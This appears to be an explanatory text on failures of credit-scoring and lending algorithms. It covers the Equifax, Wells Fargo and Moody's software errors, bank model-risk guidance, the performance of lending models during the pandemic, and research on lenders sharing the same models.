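Equifax, one of the largest American credit bureaus, sells lenders credit scores and the records behind them. On March 17, 2022, it changed the code on the server that runs its scoring models. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), the change put "test code" into live use. The server began to calculate score inputs that depend on the date from a fixed date instead of the current one.

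Suppose a model counts missed payments from the past two years, and an applicant missed one in January 2020. By March 2022 that payment is 26 months old and should no longer count. If the server measures from June 2021 instead, the payment is only 17 months old, and the applicant loses points for it. The scoring formula is the same, but one of its inputs is wrong. Equifax also sold some of these incorrect values directly, so scores that other companies calculated from them could be wrong too.

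The error lasted until April 8. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB estimated that thousands may have been offered worse terms. That number is much smaller, presumably because a lower score affects only credit applicants who fall below a lender's cut-off or into a more expensive price band.

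Lenders had little chance of noticing the error. A score of 645 looks plausible whether or not it is right, and a lender that buys scores from one bureau has nothing to compare them with. Consumers can dispute false entries in their files, and Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. But this error arose in the calculation, so a consumer could have checked every entry and found no mistakes.

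The CFPB does not explain how Equifax discovered the fault. Equifax could later correct the scores and measure the damage by comparing people's wrong scores with the right ones, but lenders had made the decisions, so Equifax could not reverse them. Someone who failed to get a mortgage in late March may have lost the house to another buyer before Equifax corrected the score.

That March, a second coding error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. Equifax fixed the code on April 12 but took until at least November to remove all the duplicates. During the cleanup it found another 10,000, some of which may have dated back to January 2020.

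In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty. Bloomberg Law's *Equifax to Pay $15 Million Over Flawed Credit Report Probes* (2025) reports that the order ended a long investigation into problems Equifax began disclosing in 2022. Most of the order concerns how Equifax handled disputes, so the penalty is a poor measure of the harm from the wrong scores. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

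### Mortgage relief at Wells Fargo

The error at Wells Fargo affected far fewer people but did much more harm to each of them. The bank used software to decide which struggling borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change to the terms of a mortgage that lets the borrower keep paying. The software overestimated the attorneys' fees for a foreclosure. HousingWire's *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications* reports that these fees helped determine whether borrowers qualified under the rules of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal relief program.

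An error that inflates legal fees harms only borrowers close to a limit. Suppose a lender adds its legal costs to the debt, and a borrower qualifies only if the new monthly payment is below $1,200. If the payment would be $1,195 with the correct fee but is $1,210 with the inflated one, the software refuses the borrower. A borrower whose payment would be $900 qualifies either way.

Wells Fargo disclosed the problem in securities filings in August and November 2018. The August figures in the table come from AP (2018) and HousingWire, and the November figures come from Fortune (2018).

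| | August filing | November filing |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wrongly denied a modification, or not offered one | about 625 | about 870 |
| Customers in this group who lost their homes | about 400 | about 545 |
| Start of the affected period | April 13, 2010 | March 15, 2010 |
| End of the affected period | October 2015 | April 30, 2018 |

The bank corrected the first error in October 2015, almost three years before it told the public. WFAE (2018), a Charlotte radio station, reports that an expanded internal review then found a related error in the same tool. The 2015 correction had not fixed this second error, which continued until the bank introduced new controls in April 2018.

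Over eight years, 870 wrong refusals come to about nine a month, few enough to go unnoticed among a national bank's ordinary refusals. The borrowers also had little evidence of the error. Wells Fargo did not charge them the inflated fees, so the wrong figure would not have appeared on a bill. Losing a house after falling behind on the mortgage also looks like the usual result of missed payments.

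Wells Fargo set aside $8 million for these customers before the second count, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. That was about $12,800 for each of the first 625, though the bank said it might pay more. IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reported that the bank also maintained there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. Some of these borrowers would probably have fallen behind again even with easier terms, but there is no way to tell which ones, because none of them got the chance to try. Even after finding and paying these customers, the bank could not easily return a house that someone else had since bought.

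### A bug that Moody's kept quiet

In the summer of 2006 the rating agency Moody's began to build its first model for rating a new kind of security, the constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO. The issuer of a CPDO sold insurance against defaults by large groups of companies, used leverage to magnify the gains and losses, and promised investors a high fixed return for ten years. In September Moody's gave the first CPDO notes Aaa, its highest rating, and by the end of the year it had rated notes from 11 more issuers.

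According to the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, a Moody's analyst in New York was helping with a CPDO in January 2007 for an investment bank whose own model gave different results. The analyst looked for the reason and found a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale, for 11 of the 12 issuers. Their notes had a combined value of just under $1 billion. A drop of 3.5 notches from Aaa leads roughly to the top of the single-A range.

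CPDOs were new, so investors had no track record to check the ratings against. Issuers had little reason to question a high rating that helped them sell their notes. The discrepancy emerged because the investment bank had built a separate model. If the bank had used the Moody's model, both firms would have reached the same wrong answer.

Moody's corrected the code on February 12, 2007, but left the ratings as they were. Members of the European committee responsible for the ratings worried about the firm's reputation. One suggested limiting the effect on the ratings by using milder assumptions, to avoid even "a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrading the notes because they were generally performing well and because it did not want to confirm a competitor's criticism of Moody's CPDO ratings.

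The committee finally began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing recent market conditions without mentioning the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May. Moody's then investigated, admitted that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure whether it had jurisdiction over a committee that met in France and Britain.

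Moody's could have reversed this error much more easily than Wells Fargo could reverse a foreclosure. It knew which notes were affected and could have published new ratings within weeks. Instead, investors kept relying on the old ratings for about a year after the analyst found the error.

### What a local officer's mistake leaves behind

A loan officer's mistake harms fewer people than a software error that affects every decision. Suppose an officer misreads the bank's rules, leaves overtime pay out of every applicant's income, and so wrongly refuses one person a month. After eight years, that is 96 people in one town. But when a manager notices the mistake, the files may list only "insufficient income" as the reason for refusal. Someone has to reread them all to find the applicants who earned overtime, and some files may not mention overtime. People whom the officer discouraged from applying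 have no file.

Small mistakes by many loan officers can harm as many people as one large software error. If 100 officers each wrongly refuse one person a year, for 100 different reasons, they will refuse 800 people in eight years. That is nearly as many as Wells Fargo's tool refused, but no single review would find them and no securities filing would report them. Counting only known errors therefore makes central software look worse than the local judgment it replaced. Some software errors also go uncounted, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about them, as Moody's did.

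To find everyone affected by a software error, a company needs to have kept the original inputs and result of each decision. It can then run the corrected program on those inputs and list the decisions that change. Many companies don't keep all of this. At the European bank where officers re-entered data, for example, the main records held only the last attempt. Even with good records, a search can be too narrow. Wells Fargo's first count, for example, missed about 245 people.

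### What the bank rules ask for

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will make costly decisions because of a model. Its central requirement was validation, which the consulting firm Protiviti (2026) divides into three parts: examining whether the model's design makes sense, monitoring the model while it is in use, and comparing its results with what later happened.

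On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps all three parts of validation and recommends that banks generally validate a model before using it. It calls for critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. It describes keeping an inventory of models as common practice and advises banks to consider whether several models could fail together because they share data or assumptions. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

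The new guidance has less force than the 2011 version, which the law firm Davis Polk says examiners had long treated as if it were law. Regulators will no longer criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the new guidance also puts more weight on the quality of a review than on whether the reviewers belong to a separate part of the organization. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

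Some of these checks are much better than others at finding a coding error:

| Check | Equifax | Wells Fargo | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old and new software on the same cases | Very likely to find it | Useful only if an older version was right | Impossible, as there was no older model |
| Repeat the calculation with separately built software | Likely to find it | Likely to find it | Found it |
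| Compare results with later outcomes | Too slow for a three-week error | No outcomes for relief the bank never gave | Too slow, as the notes were performing well |

Lenders can learn that a model is out of date, as subprime lenders' models were, by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but this comparison would probably have missed all these errors. Repeating a calculation with a second program is faster because the lender doesn't have to wait for borrowers to default. It works only if the second program doesn't contain the same mistake, so banks have a practical reason not to rely entirely on one vendor.

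The bank guidance would also have had limited reach in these cases because Equifax and Moody's are not banks. A bank that validated a FICO model would not necessarily have tested the Equifax server that ran it. Congress separately required rating agencies in 2010 to maintain internal controls over their rating methods. In 2018 Moody's agreed to pay $15 million to settle charges that its controls had failed for models used to rate mortgage securities, according to the SEC (2018).

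Wells Fargo's faulty calculation might not count as a model under the 2026 guidance. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and adding up attorneys' fees could well fit that description. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes.

It also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can take actions itself. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no requirements for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may consider how easily it could reverse a system's decisions,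 and may test its plans for suspending the system and putting right any harm.

The OCC suggests judging a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure rather than its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By that standard, a fee calculation that can cause a family to lose its home deserves close attention. But the framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic AI, so a bank could still leave an ordinary fee calculator out of both its model inventory and its AI inventory.

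## The pandemic: algorithms and people after a sudden shock

A lending model can become unreliable within days even if its code has no errors. When COVID-19 closed businesses across the United States in March 2020, lenders were relying on models fitted to years in which nothing similar had happened. The subprime models had gone wrong gradually and few people noticed, but this time everyone knew that conditions had changed, and roughly when. An underwriter could read that restaurants were closing and treat a waiter's application differently the same afternoon, while a model could be updated only after new loans provided evidence. Several researchers have used the pandemic to test whether people adapt faster than models, but the evidence that they do is weaker than it first appears.

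### Car loans on either side of a score

The data from the randomized trial that favored a car lender's algorithm ended in July 2019, so they could not show how the algorithm would have performed during the pandemic. Khoei's *When Models Fail* compares software and human underwriters at the same lenders before and after the pandemic began. American lenders that sell bonds backed by car loans must report whether software or a person approved each loan. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while people at Nissan's finance arm still approved more than half of its loans.

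At lenders that use both software and credit analysts, the software decides the clear cases and refers the harder ones to an analyst, who does not see everything behind its recommendation. Comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would therefore be unfair to the analysts.

To get a fairer comparison, Khoei looked for credit scores at which the share of loans approved by software jumped. At Nissan, it jumped by 16 percentage points at a FICO score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance arm, it jumped by 20 percentage points at 660 and 24 percentage points at 700. As in the studies of mortgages around a score of 620, borrowers just above and just below each cutoff should be almost equally risky, so a jump in defaults just above it would probably come from the software.

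The next step is to scale up the difference in default rates, because only some loans switch from people to software at the threshold. Suppose software approves 30 percent of the loans just below the threshold and 40 percent of those just above it, and the default rates are 3.0 and 3.5 percent. For every 100 loans, 10 more are approved by software and 0.5 more default. Dividing 0.5 by 10 gives an estimate that automation raised the chance of default by 5 percentage points for the loans that switched.

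Khoei published two drafts in 2025 with quite different results. The July draft ended its sample three quarters into the pandemic, so that lenders would have had little time to update their models. The September draft covers a longer period and many more loans.

| | July draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Loans near the thresholds | 13,924 | 179,968 |
| Average default rate within 36 months | 2.9% | 2.7% |
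| Automated compared with manual loans, before the pandemic | 4.5 points lower | 1.6 points higher |
| Change after the pandemic began | +6.3 points | +14.3 points |
| Automated compared with manual loans, afterward | 1.8 points higher | 15.9 points higher |

Both drafts find that automated loans got worse relative to manual ones after the pandemic began, and the change is statistically significant in each. Neither shows a reliable difference before the pandemic. The July draft says software had been ahead, but its estimated lead of 4.5 points is larger than the average default rate and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The September draft drops the claim. The results from these two lenders are therefore weak evidence that software led in good times and fell behind in bad ones.

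### Is a 14-point gap believable?

The September estimate is more than five times the average default rate, partly because of how it is scaled. Once Khoei allows for automation generally rising with credit scores, automation jumps by only about 5.6 points at the thresholds after the pandemic began. Dividing by such a small number turns a difference of 0.1 points in the default rate into an effect of 1.8 points. The standard error is also large, so the data are compatible with any effect from about 2.5 to 26 points.

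The sample's averages also show that the estimate can't describe ordinary loans. About 4 percent of the loans made before the pandemic defaulted within 36 months. The average for both periods together is 2.7 percent, so no more than about 1 percent of the later loans defaulted. Software approved roughly 40 percent of those later loans. If automated loans had defaulted 14 points more often than manual ones, the default rate for all the later loans would have been above 5 percent. The estimate could still hold for the few borrowers whose loans switched from people to software at a threshold, but the default rates just above and just below the thresholds would then have to differ by nearly as much as the average default rate.

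A simpler comparison in the July draft, covering 312,410 loans from lenders that used both methods, gives a more believable estimate. Before the pandemic, automated loans defaulted 0.5 to 1.4 points less often than manual ones, depending on which characteristics the comparison held constant. Afterward that advantage shrank by 0.4 or 0.5 points, but automated loans still did at least slightly better. Because software gets the easier applications, these figures can't establish whether software or people judged better in either period, but they suggest that software's judgment worsened somewhat relative to people's.

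Khoei also compared lenders that used only software with lenders that used both software and people, across nearly 4.5 million loans. Defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points at the fully automated lenders relative to the mixed lenders. But the two groups had very different customers. Before the pandemic, 2.2 percent of loans at fully automated lenders defaulted, compared with 8.3 percent at mixed lenders. If government aid had then halved defaults everywhere, the rate would have fallen by 1.1 points at the fully automated lenders and by about 4.2 at the mixed lenders. The fully automated lenders would appear to have lost 3 points of their advantage even if their models had not become less accurate. Defaults in the sample did fall by more than half. Khoei compared borrowers with similar scores and incomes in the same period, which removes some of this problem but probably not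 all.

### What the underwriters may have done

Khoei's explanation is that underwriters began lending more cautiously but the software did not. In the September draft, automated loans after March 2020 were larger relative to the value of the car than manual ones, even though the two groups' incomes had not diverged. Khoei infers that underwriters cut loan sizes because they expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic had hit.

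That is plausible, but the data show what lenders did, not why. Nissan or Volkswagen might instead have begun offering more generous terms to borrowers above the thresholds, such as larger loans, which default more often whoever approves them. The July draft, which covers the months when underwriters had the most reason to react, found no clear change in loan sizes.

The data also include only approved loans, so the underwriters' loans could have a lower default rate even if the underwriters wrongly refused many applicants. Some of those they refused might have repaid, since the expected wave of defaults did not come.

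Khoei found a smaller gap between automated and manual loans when the study included a third year of lending after the pandemic began. Khoei thinks lenders had refitted their models with newer data by then. Few lenders seem to have responded by moving work from software to people, since the share of loans that software approved stayed almost level from 2018 to 2022. Underwriters take time to hire and train, so a lender without any can't quickly switch to manual review.

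### The online lenders that stopped

Online lenders to small businesses had even less human judgment to use. They lend on hard information alone, such as credit scores and bank statements, and usually have no earlier relationship with the borrower. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) used daily records from a platform that passes small firms' applications to dozens of such lenders.

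Applications in March 2020 were more than double those of a year earlier. An earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), shows that the applicants also looked safer. Their average credit score was 671, up from 652, and their average bank balance was 47 percent higher. But these figures described the past, and a restaurant with an excellent record up to February might have had no customers by the end of March.

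An applicant's chance of receiving at least one offer fell from 48 percent at the start of March to 14 percent at the end. Typically, a lender kept making offers as it had in February and then stopped almost completely. A lender that had identified the firms in danger would have rejected them or charged them more, and kept lending to the rest. There was some sign of this among restaurants, whose chances of an offer fell by 18 points more than the general decline, and in states under lockdown, where applicants lost about 5 points. But the chances of strong and weak applicants fell at similar rates, and the terms of the remaining offers hardly changed. Interest rates rose only in the last week of March, by about 4 points on an average of more than 80 percent.

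Ben-David and colleagues conclude in the published version that lenders kept using their old models until they realized the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. The earlier version put more weight on funding. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from banks and investors, who can stop funding them when existing loans start to look risky. Two findings support the funding explanation. The lenders with the riskiest customers generally stopped first. And when several lenders received the same application, cautious lenders kept making offers to firms that normally less cautious lenders had turned down. Doubts about the applicant wouldn't explain that difference, because the lenders were all considering the same applicant.

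Inadequate models and a loss of funding can both explain why online lenders stopped lending, since an investor who can't tell how wrong a lender's model has become has good reason to stop funding that lender. But the two explanations suggest different reasons why banks kept lending to small firms throughout. If the models were the problem, banks may have done better because they knew their customers. If funding was the problem, the banks' advantage may have been their deposits, which tend to grow in a crisis as people look for somewhere safe to keep their savings.

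A lender that stops lending makes no bad loans, but it also turns away every applicant who would have repaid. Of 1,000 applicants, about 480 would have received an offer at the start of March and 140 at the end. Even if a fifth of the 340 who missed out would have defaulted, more than 270 firms that would have repaid went without a loan. Many of these firms may have received government-backed pandemic loans soon afterward, but those loans became available only after most online lenders had pulled back.

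### Why a model's error takes so long to measure

A lender can know in March that its model is wrong without knowing by how much, because defaults can take years to appear. In the September draft's threshold sample, 0.3 percent of car loans defaulted within 12 months and 2.7 percent within 36. A lender that waited a year would have seen only about a ninth of the three-year defaults.

Suppose the lender makes 1,000 such loans just after a shock. It should expect about 3 defaults in the first year if the risk is unchanged and 6 if the risk has doubled. But even with unchanged risk, it would see 6 or more about 8 percent of the time, so a count of 6 is weak evidence that the risk has risen. A lender with 10,000 loans would expect 30 defaults or 60, and could confidently tell which case it was in, but only after a year, when the economy might have changed again.

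Lenders can watch for early signs of default, such as a first missed payment. These signs help only if they still predict default as they did before, and a shock can change that too.

Correcting the model is just as hard. According to the July draft, which draws on Ben-David and colleagues, a lender that revised its model in March 2020 had no credible way to test the revision. Lenders usually test a new model on old loans, and they had none from an earlier pandemic. They could assume, for instance, that unemployment would double, but the result would then depend more on that assumption than on the data.

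### Good scores in bad times

Khoei notes that government relief then pushed credit scores up temporarily. Many borrowers were allowed to pause their payments, and the skipped payments did not count against them in their credit files. Households also received stimulus money, which helped them keep up with their bills and pay down their credit cards.

Suppose 1,000 people have a credit score of 700, and 100 of them lose their jobs. In an ordinary recession, most of the 100 would soon miss payments and their scores would fall well below 700, so a new lender could tell them apart. If they can pause their payments, all 1,000 still score 700. Suppose 2 percent of the people with jobs and 15 percent of those without jobs default on a new loan. The group's default rate is then 3.3 percent. A model trained on ordinary years, when almost everyone at 700 had a steady income, will predict 2 percent.

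An underwriter could have separated the two groups by asking whether the applicant was still working. As in subprime lending, the same score had come to indicate a riskier borrower, but this time because a relief policy had removed the usual warning signs. The higher scores were still partly accurate, since a household that uses a stimulus payment to clear its debts is a safer borrower for a while.

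Relief also caused errors in the other direction. Banks use models to predict losses on existing loans and decide how much money to set aside for them. According to Risk.net's *From one extreme to another*, these models predicted too much loss when employment collapsed in 2020, and banks set aside too much. When economies recovered unusually fast in 2021, lenders considered the models' figures too low. The models were based on how job losses affect loan losses when the government does much less to help. Banks adjusted the results by hand.

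### Models that held up

Algorithms have done better in other shocks. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, studied a large Chinese online lender between May and September 2017. During that period, China tightened its rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks). Lending fell and credit conditions worsened. After the change, a machine-learning model that used unconventional data predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models did.

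This result doesn't contradict Khoei's, because the study compared one kind of model with another, not with people. The shock was also milder. Tighter credit makes it harder for borrowers to replace one loan with another, and a model's training data may have included individual borrowers in that position. It would not have included a government closing most restaurants at once. The study does show that "algorithms fail in a shock" is too broad a claim, since some fail less than others.

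Bao and Huang (2021), in *Shadow Banking in a Crisis*, compared online and bank loans in China during the pandemic. The delinquency rate on the online loans tripled, while the rate on bank loans did not change significantly. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that automated lenders judged borrowers worse. Borrowers who had both kinds of loan tended to pay the bank first, and a difference in repayment by the same person can't come from how well each lender judged that person. The online lenders had also expanded credit to new and financially stretched borrowers after the outbreak, which may have been a deliberate risk.

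In the United States, by contrast, *Did fintech loans default more during the Covid-19 pandemic?* finds that personal loans from online lenders defaulted less than traditional ones. It attributes the difference to models that combine ordinary credit data with other information and can identify safe borrowers whom standard scores miss. How well online loans performed therefore seems to depend on the country, the product and the customers the lender pursued, so comparing companies is a poor way to isolate the effect of the algorithm.

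Automation can also help when a shock brings more work than staff can handle. *Do FinTech Mortgage Lenders Fill the Credit Gap?* (2022) looked at areas hit by natural disasters, where many people suddenly needed mortgages to rebuild. Online lenders increased their lending more readily than banks, without higher delinquency rates or higher interest rates for the same risk. A regional disaster need not change how well credit scores predict repayment there, so the model can remain useful when lenders are short of people to process applications. Khoei cites a similar finding by Fuster and others from the pandemic, when traditional mortgage lenders struggled to add enough loan officers to meet demand.

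### When people adapt better

People have the advantage over models when a shock changes what the hard information means and they can find other information to replace it. An underwriter who learns that an applicant's employer has closed has information that the score doesn't reflect. So does a bank officer who has handled a restaurant's account for ten years and can call the owner to ask about takeout orders. Online lenders had no such relationship. But these studies include no observations of officers making such calls during the pandemic, and deposits and collateral also protected banks, so it is still uncertain how much their knowledge of borrowers helped.

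Underwriters who know only what is in the news may react quickly to a shock and still be wrong. In March 2020, they all saw the same alarming headlines. If they had all refused restaurant workers, their errors would have been as closely correlated as those of lenders sharing a model, and would have hurt workers who kept their jobs. Defaults turned out to be low, so general caution was probably too strict for many borrowers, though it was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

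A lender also doesn't need hundreds of underwriters to react to the news. One manager can raise the approval cut-off or limit the size of loans, and the software will apply the new rule to the next application. The European bank whose officers re-entered data made such a change in January 2009. This approach needs no new repayment data and treats similar applicants alike, but it can't distinguish a cook whose restaurant has closed from one whose restaurant is busy with deliveries. And if the manager has misjudged the shock, the mistake affects every applicant near the cut-off.

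## When lenders share a model: the same applicants refused everywhere

Lenders count bad loans because they lose money on them, but a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant, and often nobody finds out that it was a mistake. The harm is small if the applicant can get a similar loan elsewhere. But if the next lender buys the same score, it may refuse the applicant too. Researchers disagree about whether shared models leave more creditworthy people without loans, and so far most of the arguments are theoretical.

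### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used records on 50 million Americans from the credit bureau TransUnion to test how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default by mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. This chance was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants.

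Many of these applicants have thin files, with few loans or few years of history. A score can be right about such people on average and still cause many wrong refusals. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10 percent, and it scores two groups of 100 applicants, each with 20 people who would default. In the group with full files, the score separates 75 people with an 8 percent risk from 25 with a 56 percent risk. The lender approves the 75 and refuses the 25, 11 of whom would have repaid. In the group with thin files, the score can only separate 50 people with a 14 percent risk from 50 with a 26 percent risk. The lender refuses all 100, including 80 who would have repaid. A lender that accepted risks of up to 30 percent would instead approve everyone with a thin file, including the 20 who would default.

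Better algorithms did little to narrow the gap in accuracy. Blattner and Nelson built their own models, including machine-learning ones that used 219 facts from each credit file. They trained separate models for each group, in case a single model suited the majority best, and also tried giving the smaller groups more weight. Neither change made a noticeable difference. Differences in the credit files, such as past defaults and sparse records, which a better model can't fill in, explained about half of the gap.

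The problem can also sustain itself, because people who can't get loans can't build a record of repaying them. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making mortgage scores equally precise across groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had been refusing inefficiently.

### Borrowers whom the usual model would refuse

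If missing data is the problem, a lender with different data should find good borrowers among applicants whom other lenders reject. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) looked for such borrowers at Upstart, an online personal loan platform whose model also uses education and job history. They compared Upstart's decisions with those of a traditional model that omits such data and was developed in coordination with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

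Upstart's model and the traditional model approved similar shares of applicants with credit scores above 740. But the traditional model would have rejected more than 30 percent of Upstart's borrowers with scores below 680, and 60 percent of those with scores below 640. Upstart's returns on borrowers with low scores were no worse than on others. When the researchers added the extra data to the traditional model, it approved significantly more people with low scores, so the data mattered as well as the algorithm. *Building Credit at Your Doorstep* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using delivery-app orders as another source of data on people with no credit history.

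Carmichael works for Upstart, and the comparison counts people Upstart approved and the traditional model would have refused, but not people Upstart refused and the traditional model would have approved. Among the loans Upstart funded, credit scores below 700 did not predict default at all. That is partly because of how Upstart chose its borrowers, since someone with a score of 620 presumably needed other strengths to get a loan. The score might still predict default well among all applicants.

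### Finding out about refused applicants

The most direct way for a lender to find its wrong refusals is to approve a few applicants at random from those its model would refuse. Suppose a lender earns $400 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,000 on each default, so that it breaks even when 11.8 percent default. From 10,000 applicants below its cut-off, it picks 500 at random and lends to them:

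| Applicants in the test | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin files | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Full files | 300 | 61 | 20% |
| All | 500 | 75 | 15% |

About 85 percent of the people this lender refuses would have repaid. Refusing them as one group made business sense, because their 15 percent default rate is above the break-even rate. But the lender was wrong to refuse people with thin files. The test loses $55,000, while lending to the thin-file applicants among the next 10,000 would earn about $650,000.

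Researchers who can't run such a test need substitutes. One of the two that Blattner and Nelson used was how applicants repaid their other loans. More than 90 percent of the mortgage applicants had another loan, so the researchers could check whether people who failed to get a mortgage kept up with their credit cards and car loans. This works only if the refusal itself doesn't change how people repay. Di Maggio and colleagues found that applicants with low scores who got an Upstart loan were later less likely to default on their credit cards than similar applicants who didn't get one. A refused applicant's card record may therefore look worse than it would have if the lender had approved the loan.

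The second substitute comes from bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators check whether banks serve all parts of their communities, and banks lend more freely just before an exam. For example, a bank might usually approve 700 of 1,000 applicants and see 28 of those borrowers default, a rate of 4 percent. Before an exam it approves 750, and 33 default. The 50 extra borrowers, who would normally have just missed out, account for 5 defaults, a rate of 10 percent. If the bank's information had been worthless, they would have defaulted at the usual 4 percent. The smaller this difference is for a group of applicants, the less able the bank is to tell which of them are more likely to default.

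Both substitutes depend on variation in lending decisions. Some lender has to accept people whom others refuse, or a bank has to lend this month to people it would refuse next month. If every lender always followed the same model, there would be far fewer such cases to learn from.

### Two lenders and a better model

Sharing a model can also make lenders worse off as a group, even when the model is more accurate than what they used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows this for two firms that each want to hire one person, and the same reasoning applies to two lenders that can each make one loan. Each lender ranks applicants by its own judgment or with a shared model. The lenders then choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

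One of the paper's formulas for imperfect rankings makes the chance of any ranking proportional to

φ⁻ᵈ

where d is the number of pairs of applicants in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. Let three applicants be worth 2, 1 and 0 to a lender, with φ equal to 2 for each lender's own judgment and 2.2 for the shared model. A lender's own judgment then puts the best applicant first 57.1 percent of the time, and the shared model does so 60.2 percent of the time. The table gives the expected value of one lender's loan.

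| This lender uses | Other lender uses its own judgment | Other lender uses the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgment | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The shared model | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each lender gains by adopting the shared model, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 it started with.

When the two lenders share a model, the value of the first lender's loan rises from 1.429 to 1.478, but the value of the second lender's loan falls from 1.054 to 1.000. Using its own judgment, the second lender might notice a good applicant whom the first had overlooked. With the shared model, it takes the next applicant on a ranking with the same mistakes. The best of the three applicants goes without a loan 12.4 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent, although the model is better at judging applicants than either lender.

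The loss in this example is tiny, and it disappears if the shared model puts the best applicant first more than about 60.5 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example in which the loss is about 4 percent. They prove that with this formula, however good the lenders' own judgment is, there is always some shared model that each lender would choose to use even though the lenders would do better overall if none of them used it. Under other assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing makes no difference or helps. A more accurate model therefore may not improve a market's decisions, but this result doesn't show that credit scores have made them worse.

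### The same accuracy, a different market

In that example the shared model was more accurate than the lenders. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) studies what happens when lenders' errors overlap but each lender is as accurate as before.

A 2025 draft, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, sets out the mechanism. Each borrower is good or bad, and also has an opacity between 0 and 1, which measures how hard the borrower is to judge. Each lender chooses how precise its screening will be, and more precision costs more. In a version where wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally common, a lender with precision α correctly judges everyone whose opacity is below

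0.5 + 0.5α

A lender with precision 0.4 is therefore right about everyone whose opacity is below 0.7 and wrong about everyone above that. Every lender with precision below 0.6, including this one, will refuse a good borrower with an opacity of 0.8. If errors were independent, a second lender with the same accuracy would approve 70 percent of the good borrowers the first had refused.

*Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model in which borrowers apply to the cheapest lenders first and try more expensive ones if refused. When lenders make similar mistakes, the market splits into three parts. Lenders with basic screening offer one low rate to borrowers who are easy to judge. Lenders that paid for better screening serve harder cases, charging more the harder the borrower is to judge. The rest lend to anyone at a very high rate without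 checking, so the good borrowers who are hardest to judge pay the most, alongside many bad ones. When lenders' errors are independent, the model produces a fairly smooth range of lenders and rates.

Everyone in the basic version eventually gets a loan, so overlapping errors harm borrowers through the interest rate they pay. Nordqvist reports that these errors can lower the rate at each level of screening and still raise the average rate. For example, with independent errors, 90 of 100 good borrowers might pay 10 percent and the other 10 might pay 30 percent, for an average of 12 percent. With overlapping errors, the two rates might fall to 9 and 28 percent, but 30 borrowers would pay the higher one, raising the average to 14.7 percent.

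Better technology can help or harm these borrowers, depending on whom it makes easier to judge. In the 2025 draft, AI that lets new lenders assess the most opaque borrowers helps even those who still borrow from indiscriminate lenders, because those lenders must cut their rates to find customers. Data sharing that makes only the most transparent borrowers cheaper to assess also helps the most opaque, but sharing data on a wider range of borrowers can leave the most opaque worse off. These results come from a theoretical model, and nobody has measured how much of the price of high-cost credit comes from lenders making the same mistakes.

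### Why being refused everywhere may be a separate wrong

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that errors shared across lenders raise a moral problem that one lender's errors do not. They concede that a lender does not usually wrong people by turning them away for a silly reason, because it has no general duty to pursue its own profits sensibly. Refusing people because of their race is wrong, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

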